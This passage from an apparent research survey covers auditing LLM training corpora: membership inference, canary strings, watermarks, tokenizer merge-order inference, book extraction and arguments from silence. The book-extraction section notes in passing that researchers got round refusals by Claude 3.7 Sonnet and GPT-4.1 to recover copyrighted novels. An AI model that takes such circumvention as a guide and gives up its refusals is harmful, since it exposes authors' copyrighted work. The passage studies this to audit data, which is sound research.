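Within one kind of text, repetition made training much easier to detect. The average effect on physics and computing papers rose almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to 32. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers that the model had trained on once, 41% of those it had trained on four times and 79% of those it had trained on eight times. The last two figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

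Later training weakened the traces. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. Early documents started with a larger effect because the learning rate was higher, so both groups ended up about equally detectable. Pretraining text is followed by far more training than this, but the experiment did not cover pretraining. Post-training left 89% of the average effect but reduced the AUC to 0.697, which is consistent with the suspicion that post-training contributed to the low pretraining scores in OLMo-Detect.

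### The argument that no test can prove training

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr (2024) argue that the whole approach cannot provide proof. They say that a newspaper accusing a developer needs the false positive rate for its own article, meaning how often a model that had not trained on the article would still give it such a low score. Measuring this would require training many copies of the model without the article. Outsiders do not know the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and they could not afford the computing power anyway.

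Testers therefore estimate the rate from imperfect substitutes. Articles published after the developer stopped collecting are certainly not in the corpus, but they differ in date and subject from the articles being tested. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but comparing them covers only one month's output. The developer may also have last crawled the newspaper a year before the cut-off, in which case the corpus contains none of that month's articles, even if it contains thousands of older ones.

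Even unpublished drafts, which match the published text in author, date and subject, can't correct for the way publication changes the rest of the web. In a thought experiment by Zhang and colleagues, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A tester compares the model's loss on the published book with its loss on the same book about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about him.

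Even with perfectly matched substitutes, a tester can misjudge the false positive rate. If half of all models trained without a certain article would predict it well by chance, and no other article had this property, the true false positive rate for that article would be 50%. A tester who had only one model and compared the article with a thousand others would estimate the rate at zero.

The Stockholm experiment gives some idea of how much these problems matter in practice. Accidents of the last kind seem fairly small, since two runs with the same data in a different order differed by an average of 0.0001 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. Related text had a much larger effect. Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.0421 per token because the model had trained on other papers from the same site, while inserted papers gained only 0.0232 from their own inclusion.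 A tester without well-matched unseen papers could easily mistake the effect of related papers for the effect of inclusion.

The argument is strongest for closed commercial models, because nobody outside the company can rerun the training. It also concerns proof that would hold up in court, and an auditor might accept weaker evidence. But an auditor who wants to show that a text is absent has the same problem in reverse, because they would need to know the test's true positive rate for that particular text.

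### Planted texts

Zhang and colleagues accept that a publisher can get around the problem by planning ahead. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Later, a tester calculates a model's loss on all one billion possible numbers and ranks them. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is no more likely than any other to come near the top, so

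false positive rate ≤ *k* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of possibilities and *k* the lowest rank the tester will accept. If the tester accepts only the top 1,000 of a billion, the false positive rate is at most one in a million. Nobody has to know anything about the corpus.

This works only if the publisher draws the number at random and nobody copies it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where only a crawler is likely to read it. But the programs that extract prose from web pages may remove hidden text along with the menus, and one exposure to the string might affect the model too little to detect. The newspaper also can't plant anything in articles that crawlers have already collected.

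Watermarks extend the idea from one string to a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software writes or rewrites the text, slightly favouring the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will favour them too. According to Zhang and colleagues, testers can detect this with few false alarms even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. An article that a reporter wrote in 1985 has no watermark, so the method suits future publications better than an archive.

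They also accept it as sound evidence of training on a text if a long passage can be extracted from the model word for word, since a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from individual documents should add up over a large collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines several membership scores into one number for each text, then tests whether these numbers differ statistically between a suspect collection and a held-out collection that the developer cannot have used. With 1,000 texts and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method distinguished the training and held-out parts of The Pile with *p*-values below 0.1, a lenient threshold for accusing a developer.

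Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to combine paragraphs into documents and documents into collections. They concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester has several documents. The Stockholm figure of 13 pairs is consistent with this.

All of these results assume that the suspect and held-out collections differ only in whether the model trained on them. If they differ systematically in other ways, a larger collection makes the test less reliable, because those differences do not average out. Banaei and colleagues compared unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with sets of 13 papers that they had never inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training text in more than 99.9% of trials. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership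 Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that a dataset-inference method used as a baseline classified every collection as training data.

A newspaper with a consistent style and a set of unpublished articles might come close to meeting the assumption. Even then, a positive result would show only that the developer used some of the collection, not which articles were missing.

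### Lists with a known error rate

A method first released in October 2025 aims to identify individual texts that a model was trained on and limit the share of those identifications that are wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this share the false identification rate in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. If the target is 5% and the method identifies 100 texts, about five should be wrong on average.

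The tester starts with *n* texts that the model certainly did not train on. Each candidate gets a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of unseen texts with a score as low or lower) ÷ (*n* + 1)

With 99 unseen texts, a candidate that scores lower than all of them has a *p*-value of 1/100. The tester then sorts the *m* candidates from the lowest *p*-value to the highest and finds the largest *k* for which

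*k*-th *p*-value ≤ target × *k* ÷ *m*

The first *k* candidates go on the list. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical tool. Liu and colleagues add a step that estimates what share of the candidates are training texts and uses that estimate to lengthen the list.

In one experiment with a target of 5%, the actual rate was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. However, the guarantee requires the known unseen texts to come from the same distribution as the candidates that the model did not train on. The experiment met this requirement automatically because it used WikiMIA, where both groups consist of pages from after January 2023. A real auditor would have candidates from many years and known unseen texts mostly from recent months. The guarantee would then not apply, and an old article that the developer never collected could have a low score just because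 its subject is familiar.

*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for such a mismatch. The method learns from the available unseen texts how the score depends on content, then predicts the scores that better-matched unseen texts would have had. It assumes that content alone determines the scores of unseen texts, whichever group they come from, and that the two groups overlap enough for the prediction to be reliable. It also requires some known training texts, and it estimates how much a model leaks overall rather than whether a particular text was in the corpus.

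Controlling errors may also mean that the tester identifies very few training texts. Banaei and colleagues ran a similar procedure, with a 5% error target, on sets in which half of the candidates were training texts. The plain comparison with the twin identified none of the 4,832 inserted documents. The refined score identified 54 on average, and essentially none when training texts made up 5% or less of the candidates.

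### Rare and minority texts

An auditor of missing text cares most about writing that is scarce on the web, and there are several reasons to expect the tests to do badly on it.

Such writing tends to appear only once. The 300 surviving articles from the minority-language newspaper have no copies on other sites, while a famous speech may have thousands. If the Stockholm results carry over, an individual article will be nearly undetectable if the model was trained on it only once.

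A model trained on very little text in a minority language will predict all text in that language badly, so the loss score is likely to classify even the 300 training articles as unseen. Ke and colleagues note that tests can also make the opposite error and classify predictable unseen text as training text. This might happen with a formulaic death notice.

A threshold that suits one kind of text can also be wrong for another. In the Stockholm experiment, unseen scientific papers had the highest scores, so their scores determined the threshold for every kind of text. When Banaei and colleagues gave each kind its own threshold, the test detected 52.0% of the inserted Stack Exchange posts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 5.5% of the full-length papers. The test can therefore detect some short, formulaic texts, provided the tester has an excellent reference model and enough unseen texts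 of the same kind.

A minority-language newspaper has trouble supplying those unseen texts. Its paper-only issues are certainly unseen, but they are decades older than the articles on its website. Suppose the editors find 99 suitable unseen articles and test 300 candidates with a 5% target. With 99 unseen articles, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.01. Without the extra step that Liu and colleagues add, the procedure would flag either at least 60 articles or none, because its threshold reaches 0.01 only at 60 articles (0.05 × 60 ÷ 300 = 0.01).

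The tests could also cause an auditor to miss a gap in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. They concluded that a test may identify a group the model has memorised without showing which members were in the data. If a model trained on 300 of the newspaper's articles, its predictions for the other 5,700 would probably improve too. A test might then flag some of those as training text, although the developer never had them.

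There is little direct evidence on how a text's language affects these tests. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) tested an attack on small BERT-type classifiers after fine-tuning, a second round of training on a narrower task. Its accuracy was 0.50 in French and 0.51 to 0.54 in Spanish and Italian. In OLMo-Detect, the better tests had an average AUC of 0.59 on Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers from the post-training stage. Neither result concerns pretraining text in a small language.

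However, Duan and colleagues found it easier to recognise unseen texts as unseen when the texts shared fewer word sequences with the corpus. The distinctive wording of a small newspaper might therefore help a tester, if the effect comes from traces of training and not from the difficulty of the language.

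## Reconstructing corpora that developers do not disclose

Membership scores apply to one text or collection at a time, and legally required summaries leave out most of what an auditor wants to know. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct undisclosed corpora from other evidence. Four kinds have proved useful: a published recipe, the model's tokenizer, text the model has memorised, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

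### Following a published recipe

OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, but it did publish the rule for collecting it, which was to take pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net votes. Two academic researchers, Gokaslan and Cohen, followed that rule to make their own version, which they released as OpenWebText. Desai and colleagues note that developers have since used OpenWebText to train RoBERTa and other models, and that The Pile includes it.

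To rebuild a corpus like WebText, researchers need a description of how it was built, Reddit's old links and vote counts, and linked pages that are still online. They collect the links, fetch the pages, extract the text and remove duplicates. They can match OpenAI's selection rule, its restriction to English and its exclusion of Wikipedia, whose articles appeared in OpenAI's test data. The result can also be about the same size. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenWebText at about 9 billion tokens, which at four or five characters a token is close to WebText's 40 gigabytes.

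Nobody can recover the web as it was when OpenAI fetched it, because some pages have since changed or gone offline. OpenAI also never fully documented its processing, so a replica may keep pages that OpenAI discarded. The main published check is OpenAI's list of the most frequent domains, which doesn't help to verify small sites. Comparing vocabularies would not show whether a replica has the right pages either. Kim and colleagues found that OpenWebText, C4 and two newer corpora all contained nearly every word in a set of standard tests, and differed mainly in how often each word occurred.

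For claims about absence, a developer's selection rule is more useful than a reconstructed corpus. If no Reddit link to the minority-language newspaper ever got three votes, OpenAI's rule excluded all of its articles, and an auditor can conclude this without rebuilding the corpus. An article's absence from OpenWebText is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's corpus lacked it, because the page may have disappeared between OpenAI's crawl and OpenWebText's.

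Both inferences assume that the recipe is complete and that the developer followed it. There is some reason to doubt this for WebText, because GPT-2's tokenizer seems to have been trained on many books.

### What the order of merges reveals

Developers often publish the tokenizer even for a closed model, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. The algorithm starts with single bytes (for English, single letters), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often within words, and merges that pair into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The tokenizer lists these merges in order. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination common in code and rare in prose.

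Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to work out the mix of text. As an invented example, suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on English and Dutch only. An auditor counts three letter pairs in samples of each language:

| Pair | Per 10,000 letters of English | Per 10,000 letters of Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| en | 120 | 360 |
| th | 300 | 40 |
| ij | 0 | 200 |

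The first merge on the developer's list is "en" and the second is "th". If *e* is the share of English, "en" must have been at least as common in the mix as "th":

120*e* + 360(1 − *e*) ≥ 300*e* + 40(1 − *e*), so *e* ≤ 0.64

"Th" must in turn have been at least as common as "ij":

300*e* + 40(1 − *e*) ≥ 200(1 − *e*), so *e* ≥ 0.35

Two merges limit the English share to between 35% and 64%, and thousands more would narrow the range. In practice, the auditor's samples differ from the developer's text, so no set of shares satisfies every inequality. The auditor therefore looks for the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

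Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes. Converting their mean squared errors into percentage points gives these typical errors for a category's share:

| Test | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ten languages, samples from the same source as the training text | 0.015 points |
| Five kinds of text (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 1.3 points |
| Ten languages, web text for training but samples from Wikipedia | 1.7 points |

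A real audit is more like the last test than the first, because the auditor does not know where the developer's text came from. The languages in that test averaged 10% of the mix, so an error of 1.7 points still leaves a useful estimate. The same error would make the estimate useless for a language with a share of 0.1%.

The researchers then applied the method to published tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Languages other than English | Code | Books in English |
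|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2% | 62.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 32.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 3.7% | 57.5% | 17.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.6% | 18.3% | 9.6% |

Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, as expected from OpenAI's description, but also 15.4% books. OpenAI had noticed some books in WebText, and Hayase and colleagues suggest there may be more than it realised. Their method could also be overestimating books, because it is least accurate at distinguishing between kinds of English. For Meta's first Llama tokenizer, the estimate was 23.1% books, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix from the model.

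A tokenizer is evidence only of the text its makers trained it on. The estimates for GPT-4o give Georgian and Chinese the same share, 0.8%, although the web has far more Chinese. If the estimates are right, OpenAI probably balanced the languages on purpose when it built the tokenizer, and the pretraining corpus could have had different proportions.

Some developers reuse all or part of an existing tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's and reflect OpenAI's choices, so an auditor can learn about Meta's choices only from the last 27,744. Pythia and the first OLMo models reuse a tokenizer trained on The Pile. An auditor therefore has to establish who made a tokenizer before drawing conclusions from it, as historians do with any document.

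The method can support a claim that a whole language is absent. The estimates for the first Llama tokenizer give 0.0% for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and Meta did not list any of them among the 20 languages it said it had taken from Wikipedia. But Japanese is not on that list either, and its estimate is 0.3%, so an estimate of a few tenths of a percent may be either stray text or error. A language like the newspaper's, with 1.7 tokens per million, would get 0.0% whether the corpus contained its ten million tokens or none.

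Developers can also stop publishing the evidence, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude 3's tokenizer closed. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the merge list, and that a vocabulary alone reveals much less. Leaving out the merge list protects a developer only if the vocabulary is also shuffled. Tokens are usually numbered in the order the algorithm created them, and Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone who knows this order can reconstruct the merges.

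### Estimating the share of a single token

In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (August 2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues use the token numbers directly to estimate how often each token occurred in the hidden text. They first trained tokenizers on corpora they could count and plotted each token's number against its share of the text. On logarithmic scales, the points formed a similar downward-sloping cloud for every language and kind of text they tried.

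They then drew up to 14 lines through the cloud at different heights. For a token in an undisclosed corpus, each line gives a possible share at that token's number. The estimate is an average of these shares, giving more weight to those with many known tokens nearby. To estimate a language's share, they divided each token's share among languages according to how often the token occurs in known samples of each, then added up each language's portions.

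In controlled tests, the average error was as low as 3.00% for tokens and 3.08% for whole categories. The most realistic test used the tokenizer of SmolLM, an open model whose training corpus is 87.30% educational web pages, 11.11% synthetic text and 1.59% Python code. In that test, the error was about 6% for both tokens and categories, compared with 9% on categories for the earlier merge-order method. It is hard to tell from these averages how accurately the method estimated the smallest component.

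The percentages are also less precise than they look. In a further test on Pythia's tokenizer, the 4.9% error was in the logarithm of a token's share of the corpus. If a token makes up one millionth of a corpus, the base-10 logarithm of its share is −6. Five percent of 6 is 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2, so a 5% error means the estimated share is wrong by a factor of two. The 3% and 6% figures are probably also errors in the logarithm, although the paper just calls them relative errors. The method uses only a token's number, so it has to give neighbouring tokens almost the same estimate, but the researchers' plots show that neighbours can differ a good deal.

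An estimate that is off by a factor of two can still show that a corpus has hundreds of times more text in one language than in another. But this kind of estimate can't be made for anything too rare to have its own token. The name of a capital city may have one, but the name of a fishing town will almost certainly be split into common fragments, whose frequencies don't show how often the town is mentioned.

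### Guessing names in novels

The third kind of evidence is text that a model can reproduce. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. Always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right.

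GPT-4 supplied 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter novel and 57% in *1984*. Most books scored far lower, and the averages varied widely by category:

| Fiction | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| From outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
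| By Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 tended to score higher on books whose text appeared more often on the web. The researchers searched Google for ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Strings from the first Harry Potter novel had 3,074 results on average, while those from *A Game of Thrones* had 41. Chang and colleagues think popularity explains both the web copies and the memorisation.

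Many of the copyrighted passages turned up on Goodreads, where readers post quotations, and on study sites such as Course Hero and Quizlet. GPT-4 could have memorized much of a novel from such sites even if OpenAI never had the book. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether a given book was in the training data.

They could check one of their results. They also tried the test on BERT, which trained partly on BookCorpus. BERT got almost nothing right except on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it supplied 13% of the names. They then searched a public copy of BookCorpus and found the novel there, along with *Outlander* and *The Lost Symbol*. All three were commercially published, although the makers of BookCorpus had described its authors as unpublished.

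### Extracting whole books

Supplying a name is a long way from reproducing a book. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 complete books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two of the models complied immediately, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 the researchers had to get round refusals. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered:

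| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each figure comes from one run, with settings tuned for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers generally recovered more when they restarted at each chapter, so GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusal as much as its memorisation.

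Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that, according to an earlier study, Meta's Llama 3.1 had highly memorised. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of an ordinary book someone could extract.

The long passages are very strong evidence that these texts were in the training data, since readers' quotations on Goodreads can hardly account for 9,070 nearly exact words. But the study gives no measured false positive rate. Its only control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The first step failed for that book on every model, as it should have.

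The test also failed on every model for *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. The book was in Books3, which many developers have used, so some or all of the models may well have trained on it. The test therefore gave the same result for a book that may have been present as for one that was almost certainly absent. It can produce good evidence that a book was in a corpus, but its failure is hardly evidence either way.

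An auditor also has to be careful about what counts as recovered text. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a fluent scene with the right characters and a similar plot, but no passage matched the novel's text for long enough to count. Someone without a copy of the novel could easily have mistaken the scene for part of the book.

### Training a model to reconstruct a text

Researchers can also retrain an open-weight model. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending. They use reinforcement learning to reward a copy of the model for generating endings that resemble the true ending or one of several decoys from other texts. They then measure how close the model gets to the true ending. They expect texts from the original training data to be easier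 to reconstruct.

They tried this on three sets of pretraining text and compared it with the best score that only examines probabilities, as in ordinary membership tests:

| Test set | Model | AUC, active reconstruction | AUC, best probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from books | Llama 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Versions of Wikipedia pages | Qwen2 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Scientific papers | Olmo 3 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

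The method beat the older scores every time, which suggests that weights contain traces that ordinary tests don't detect. But in the tests on books and papers, the unseen texts are newer than the training texts, the same flaw that inflated earlier results on WikiMIA. Only the Wikipedia test was designed to reduce the difference in dates, and its AUC was 0.61, which is better than chance but much too low to identify individual pages.

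Despite its name, the method recovers very little text. For the books, the endings it produced contained on average 2.4% of the word sequences in the real ones. It also needs the candidate text as an input, so it cannot find a document the auditor does not already have. It has trouble distinguishing a text from a paraphrase too. When the researchers paraphrased the scientific papers, the AUC fell only to 0.90. They count paraphrases as a "soft" form of membership, which makes sense when checking whether a model has seen test questions but would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a particular document is missing.

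### Working back from the weights

The weights can also guide a search for documents similar to the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The difference shows the direction in which training moved the weights. The method then computes the direction in which each document in a large public collection would move them, called the document's gradient, and selects the documents whose gradients match best.

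The researchers checked the selection by training a new model on it. In sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on random documents was 65% accurate, and one trained on the selected documents was 80% accurate. The benchmark was 88%, so the selection closed about two thirds of the gap. In a second experiment, with web documents, the selection lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for an expert model.

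This worked even though the researchers knew none of the true training data. The result is a substitute for that data, a set of documents that teach a model roughly the same things. A story about one football match may replace a story about another. The selection also cannot include anything missing from the public collection, such as a newspaper that a crawler never found.

A bigger obstacle to auditing pretraining is that the method needs the weights from before the training being audited. Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model and a fine-tuned one, but pretraining starts from random weights that they rarely publish. Even with those weights, the auditor would have to explain the combined effect of trillions of tokens.

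### Completing a text that was never in the corpus

All the evidence from memorised text depends on the assumption that a model can reproduce only what it trained on. This is roughly true of words, but a model can reproduce a document it did not train on. Yin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu, Choquette-Choo and others whose title gives its conclusion: *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

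The simplest explanation for a model reciting a text that its corpus does not contain in full is that it learned the text from fragments. For example, a corpus might have no complete copy of a 160-word speech but include three news reports that quote words 1 to 60, 40 to 120 and 100 to 160. A model that has memorised the reports can recite the entire speech, because each quotation overlaps with the next. An auditor who tested the model would conclude that the corpus contained the full speech, even though a search of the corpus would not find it.

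A model can also complete some text easily because it follows a pattern, such as a standard software licence with a new company's name in it or one of the newspaper's formulaic death notices. In other cases the corpus may have held a slightly different version of the text, such as another edition or translation, and deduplication may have removed the version the auditor is testing.

A name-guessing test is even easier for a model to pass without having seen the text. One of Chang and colleagues' examples is a passage from *Things Fall Apart* in which a man and his family go out to plant yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", but a study guide that describes Okonkwo as a yam farmer might have been enough.

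Some researchers define membership by behaviour, so that a text counts as training data if the model acts as though it had seen it. That definition may suit a dispute over copying, but an auditor looking for gaps needs to distinguish texts the developer collected from texts the model only appears to have seen. If a model can recite one famous editorial from a library's 1930s newspapers, the library still can't tell whether the developer collected the newspapers, because the editorial may have been reprinted elsewhere.

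### How editors restore lost texts

Textual scholars face a similar problem when the original of an ancient or medieval work is lost. An editor uses shared mistakes to work out which surviving copies descend from which, then infers what their common ancestor contained. When a passage is corrupt in every copy, the editor may propose a reading and mark it as a conjecture.

If a model reproduced a novel together with a scanning error found only in the Books3 copy, the error would be good evidence that the developer had used that file or one derived from it. Ahmed and colleagues checked the models' output against texts from Books3, so an auditor could look for such errors in the same kind of data.

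The comparison otherwise fails in several ways. Scribes mostly copied one work at a time and tried to reproduce it, whereas a model blends everything it has trained on and fills any gap with fluent prose. GPT-4.1's scene from *A Game of Thrones* is in effect a long conjecture that isn't marked as one. Independent copies are also scarce. Ten answers from one model all come from a single witness, and if four models recite *1984*, their developers may all have downloaded the same file.

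A corpus also lacks the fixed order of a book. When a book loses a leaf, a sentence usually breaks off, and the editor can see that something is gone. Removing a document from a corpus leaves no such break, because the documents are separate. Reconstructing a corpus is closer to reconstructing a medieval library from the books its readers quoted, which would recover the works they loved but hardly any they never opened.

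### Common text comes first

Each method recovers frequent material most easily. A tokenizer merges the most common pairs first and leaves out rare ones. Models memorise passages that appear many times. A search through the weights favours documents that resemble large parts of the training data, and OpenWebText is limited to pages that Reddit users liked and that stayed online. A reconstruction therefore reproduces the bias of the original corpus and can increase it.

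Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 novels, ten of which are famous and quoted thousands of times. An auditor extracts nine of the famous novels and one of the other 990. Famous novels make up 1% of the corpus but 90% of what the auditor has recovered. Someone who treated the recovered books as a representative sample would wrongly conclude that the developer had collected mostly famous novels.

GPT-4 scored low on novels by Black authors. OpenAI may have collected few of these novels, or it may have collected all of them and websites may quote them less. The scores are reasonable evidence that the training data contained fewer passages from them than from science fiction, but they do not show that any of the novels was absent.

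| Evidence | Claim about absence it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | Pages that the stated rule excludes were not collected under it | A page missing from the replica was missing from the original |
| Tokenizer | A major language made up almost none of the tokenizer's training text | A small language or a particular work was missing from the corpus |
| Memorised text | Passages from one group of books were probably scarcer than those from another | A book the model cannot reproduce was missing |
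| Weights before and after training | None | A document the search did not select was unused |

An auditor can support a claim that an individual work is absent only if the developer has published a rule for building the corpus that is precise enough to exclude that work. OpenAI's rule for WebText was that precise, but few developers of commercial models now publish one.

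## When failing to find a text shows that it is missing

When an auditor searches a corpus for an article and does not find it, either the corpus lacks the article or the search missed it. Historians face a similar uncertainty when no source mentions an event. They have worked out when an argument from silence is sound, and philosophers have since quantified the strength of such arguments.

### When historians trust a silence

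Langlois and Seignobos traced the argument from silence to the everyday feeling that if something were true, we would have heard of it. They thought this feeling was justified only when somebody was bound to notice the fact and write it down, and the record was bound to survive. Usually at least one of these conditions fails. They wrote that anyone who collects reports of earthquakes or stranded whales learns how many cases leave no written trace. Officials also kept the complaints of the lower classes out of the record, and historians who found no complaints imagined "good old times" in which nobody suffered.

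They accepted the argument when an author set out to list everything of a certain kind and knew all of it. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices, covers all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. They also accepted it for facts too striking to leave out. Gregory of Tours could not have described the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, if there had been any. But it is easy to misjudge what an author would have mentioned. Pliny the Younger wrote two detailed letters about the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 but did not mention the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum.

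Some historians reject the argument altogether. Evidence Explained's *Negative Evidence?* (2014) quotes David Hackett Fischer's view that negative evidence is "no evidence at all". The historian David Henige was less hostile. In a passage quoted in Vridar's *the positive value of a negative case in historical enquiry* (2015), he described a sceptic who doubts but seldom denies, suspending judgement because more evidence may turn up. He also wrote that historians must respect "contextually suggestive silence" and find out whether it is real. For an auditor, that means searching again in a different way before declaring a text missing.

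### From conditions to probabilities

In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew turned the classical conditions into three probabilities, which Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* explains and extends. They are the probability that the author noticed the event if it happened, the probability that the author recorded it if they noticed it, and the probability that the record survived and historians know of it. Multiplying the three gives roughly the chance that we would have a record if the event happened. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60%.

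The argument from silence is weaker still when it passes through more than one writer. Milstead's example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who did not report that Papias mentioned them. This argument depends on six probabilities, three for each writer. If each is 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels from 50% to only about 51%.

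Text passes through a similar chain to reach a corpus. Suppose someone searches a corpus for news of a strike at the fish cannery in the earlier example, finds nothing, and concludes that there was no strike. Only 300 of the town newspaper's 6,000 online articles, or 5%, reached the corpus. If the newspaper had a 90% chance of reporting a strike online, the corpus would have a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05) of containing the report. Finding no report therefore raises the probability that there was no strike only from 50% to 51%.

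An auditor has an easier question, which is whether the corpus contains the article. The answer depends only on how well the search works.

### The odds after a negative result

Absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence, contrary to the popular motto. Stephens (2011) showed this in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If bear tracks outside a cabin are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking and finding no tracks makes a visit less likely.

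The person must look and take into account everything they know. In one of Stephens's examples, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, so there would be no tracks whether or not a bear had been there. Common Crawl's public index posed the same problem when it hid captures of nytimes.com.

Stephens's argument gives the direction in which a failed search should move our beliefs, but not how far. For that, an auditor needs the test's error rates:

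odds of absence afterwards = odds of absence before × (1 − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − true positive rate)

The numerator is the chance of a negative result if the text is absent, and the denominator is the chance of a negative result if it is present. For a search, the true positive rate is recall, the share of texts in the corpus that the search finds. The table uses illustrative rates to compare a membership test with a good search of an open corpus.

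| | Membership test | Full-text search |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 5% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Negative results for 1,000 texts in the corpus | 950 | 20 |
| Negative results for 1,000 texts not in it | 990 | 999 |
| Odds of absence multiplied by | 1.04 | 50 |
| Probability of absence, starting from 50% | 51% | 98% |

The true positive rate matters far more than the false positive rate here. If the search's false positive rate were 5% instead of 0.1%, the probability that the text is missing would still be 97.9%. But researchers usually set membership tests to keep false positives rare, even though the tests then miss most training texts.

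A tester could loosen the threshold until the test flagged 95% of training texts. The best method in OLMo-Detect had an AUC of 0.61 on pretraining text. If its scores for training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold would also flag about 89% of unseen texts. For a text with a 50% chance of being absent, a negative result would raise that chance to 68%, but only about one absent text in nine would produce a negative result.

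The conclusion also depends on how likely the text was to be missing before the test. If an auditor already knows from a newspaper's records that only 5% of its articles reached the corpus, any one article has a 95% chance of being absent, and a negative membership test raises this to 95.2%. An auditor who reported only the final figure would credit the test with what the records had already shown.

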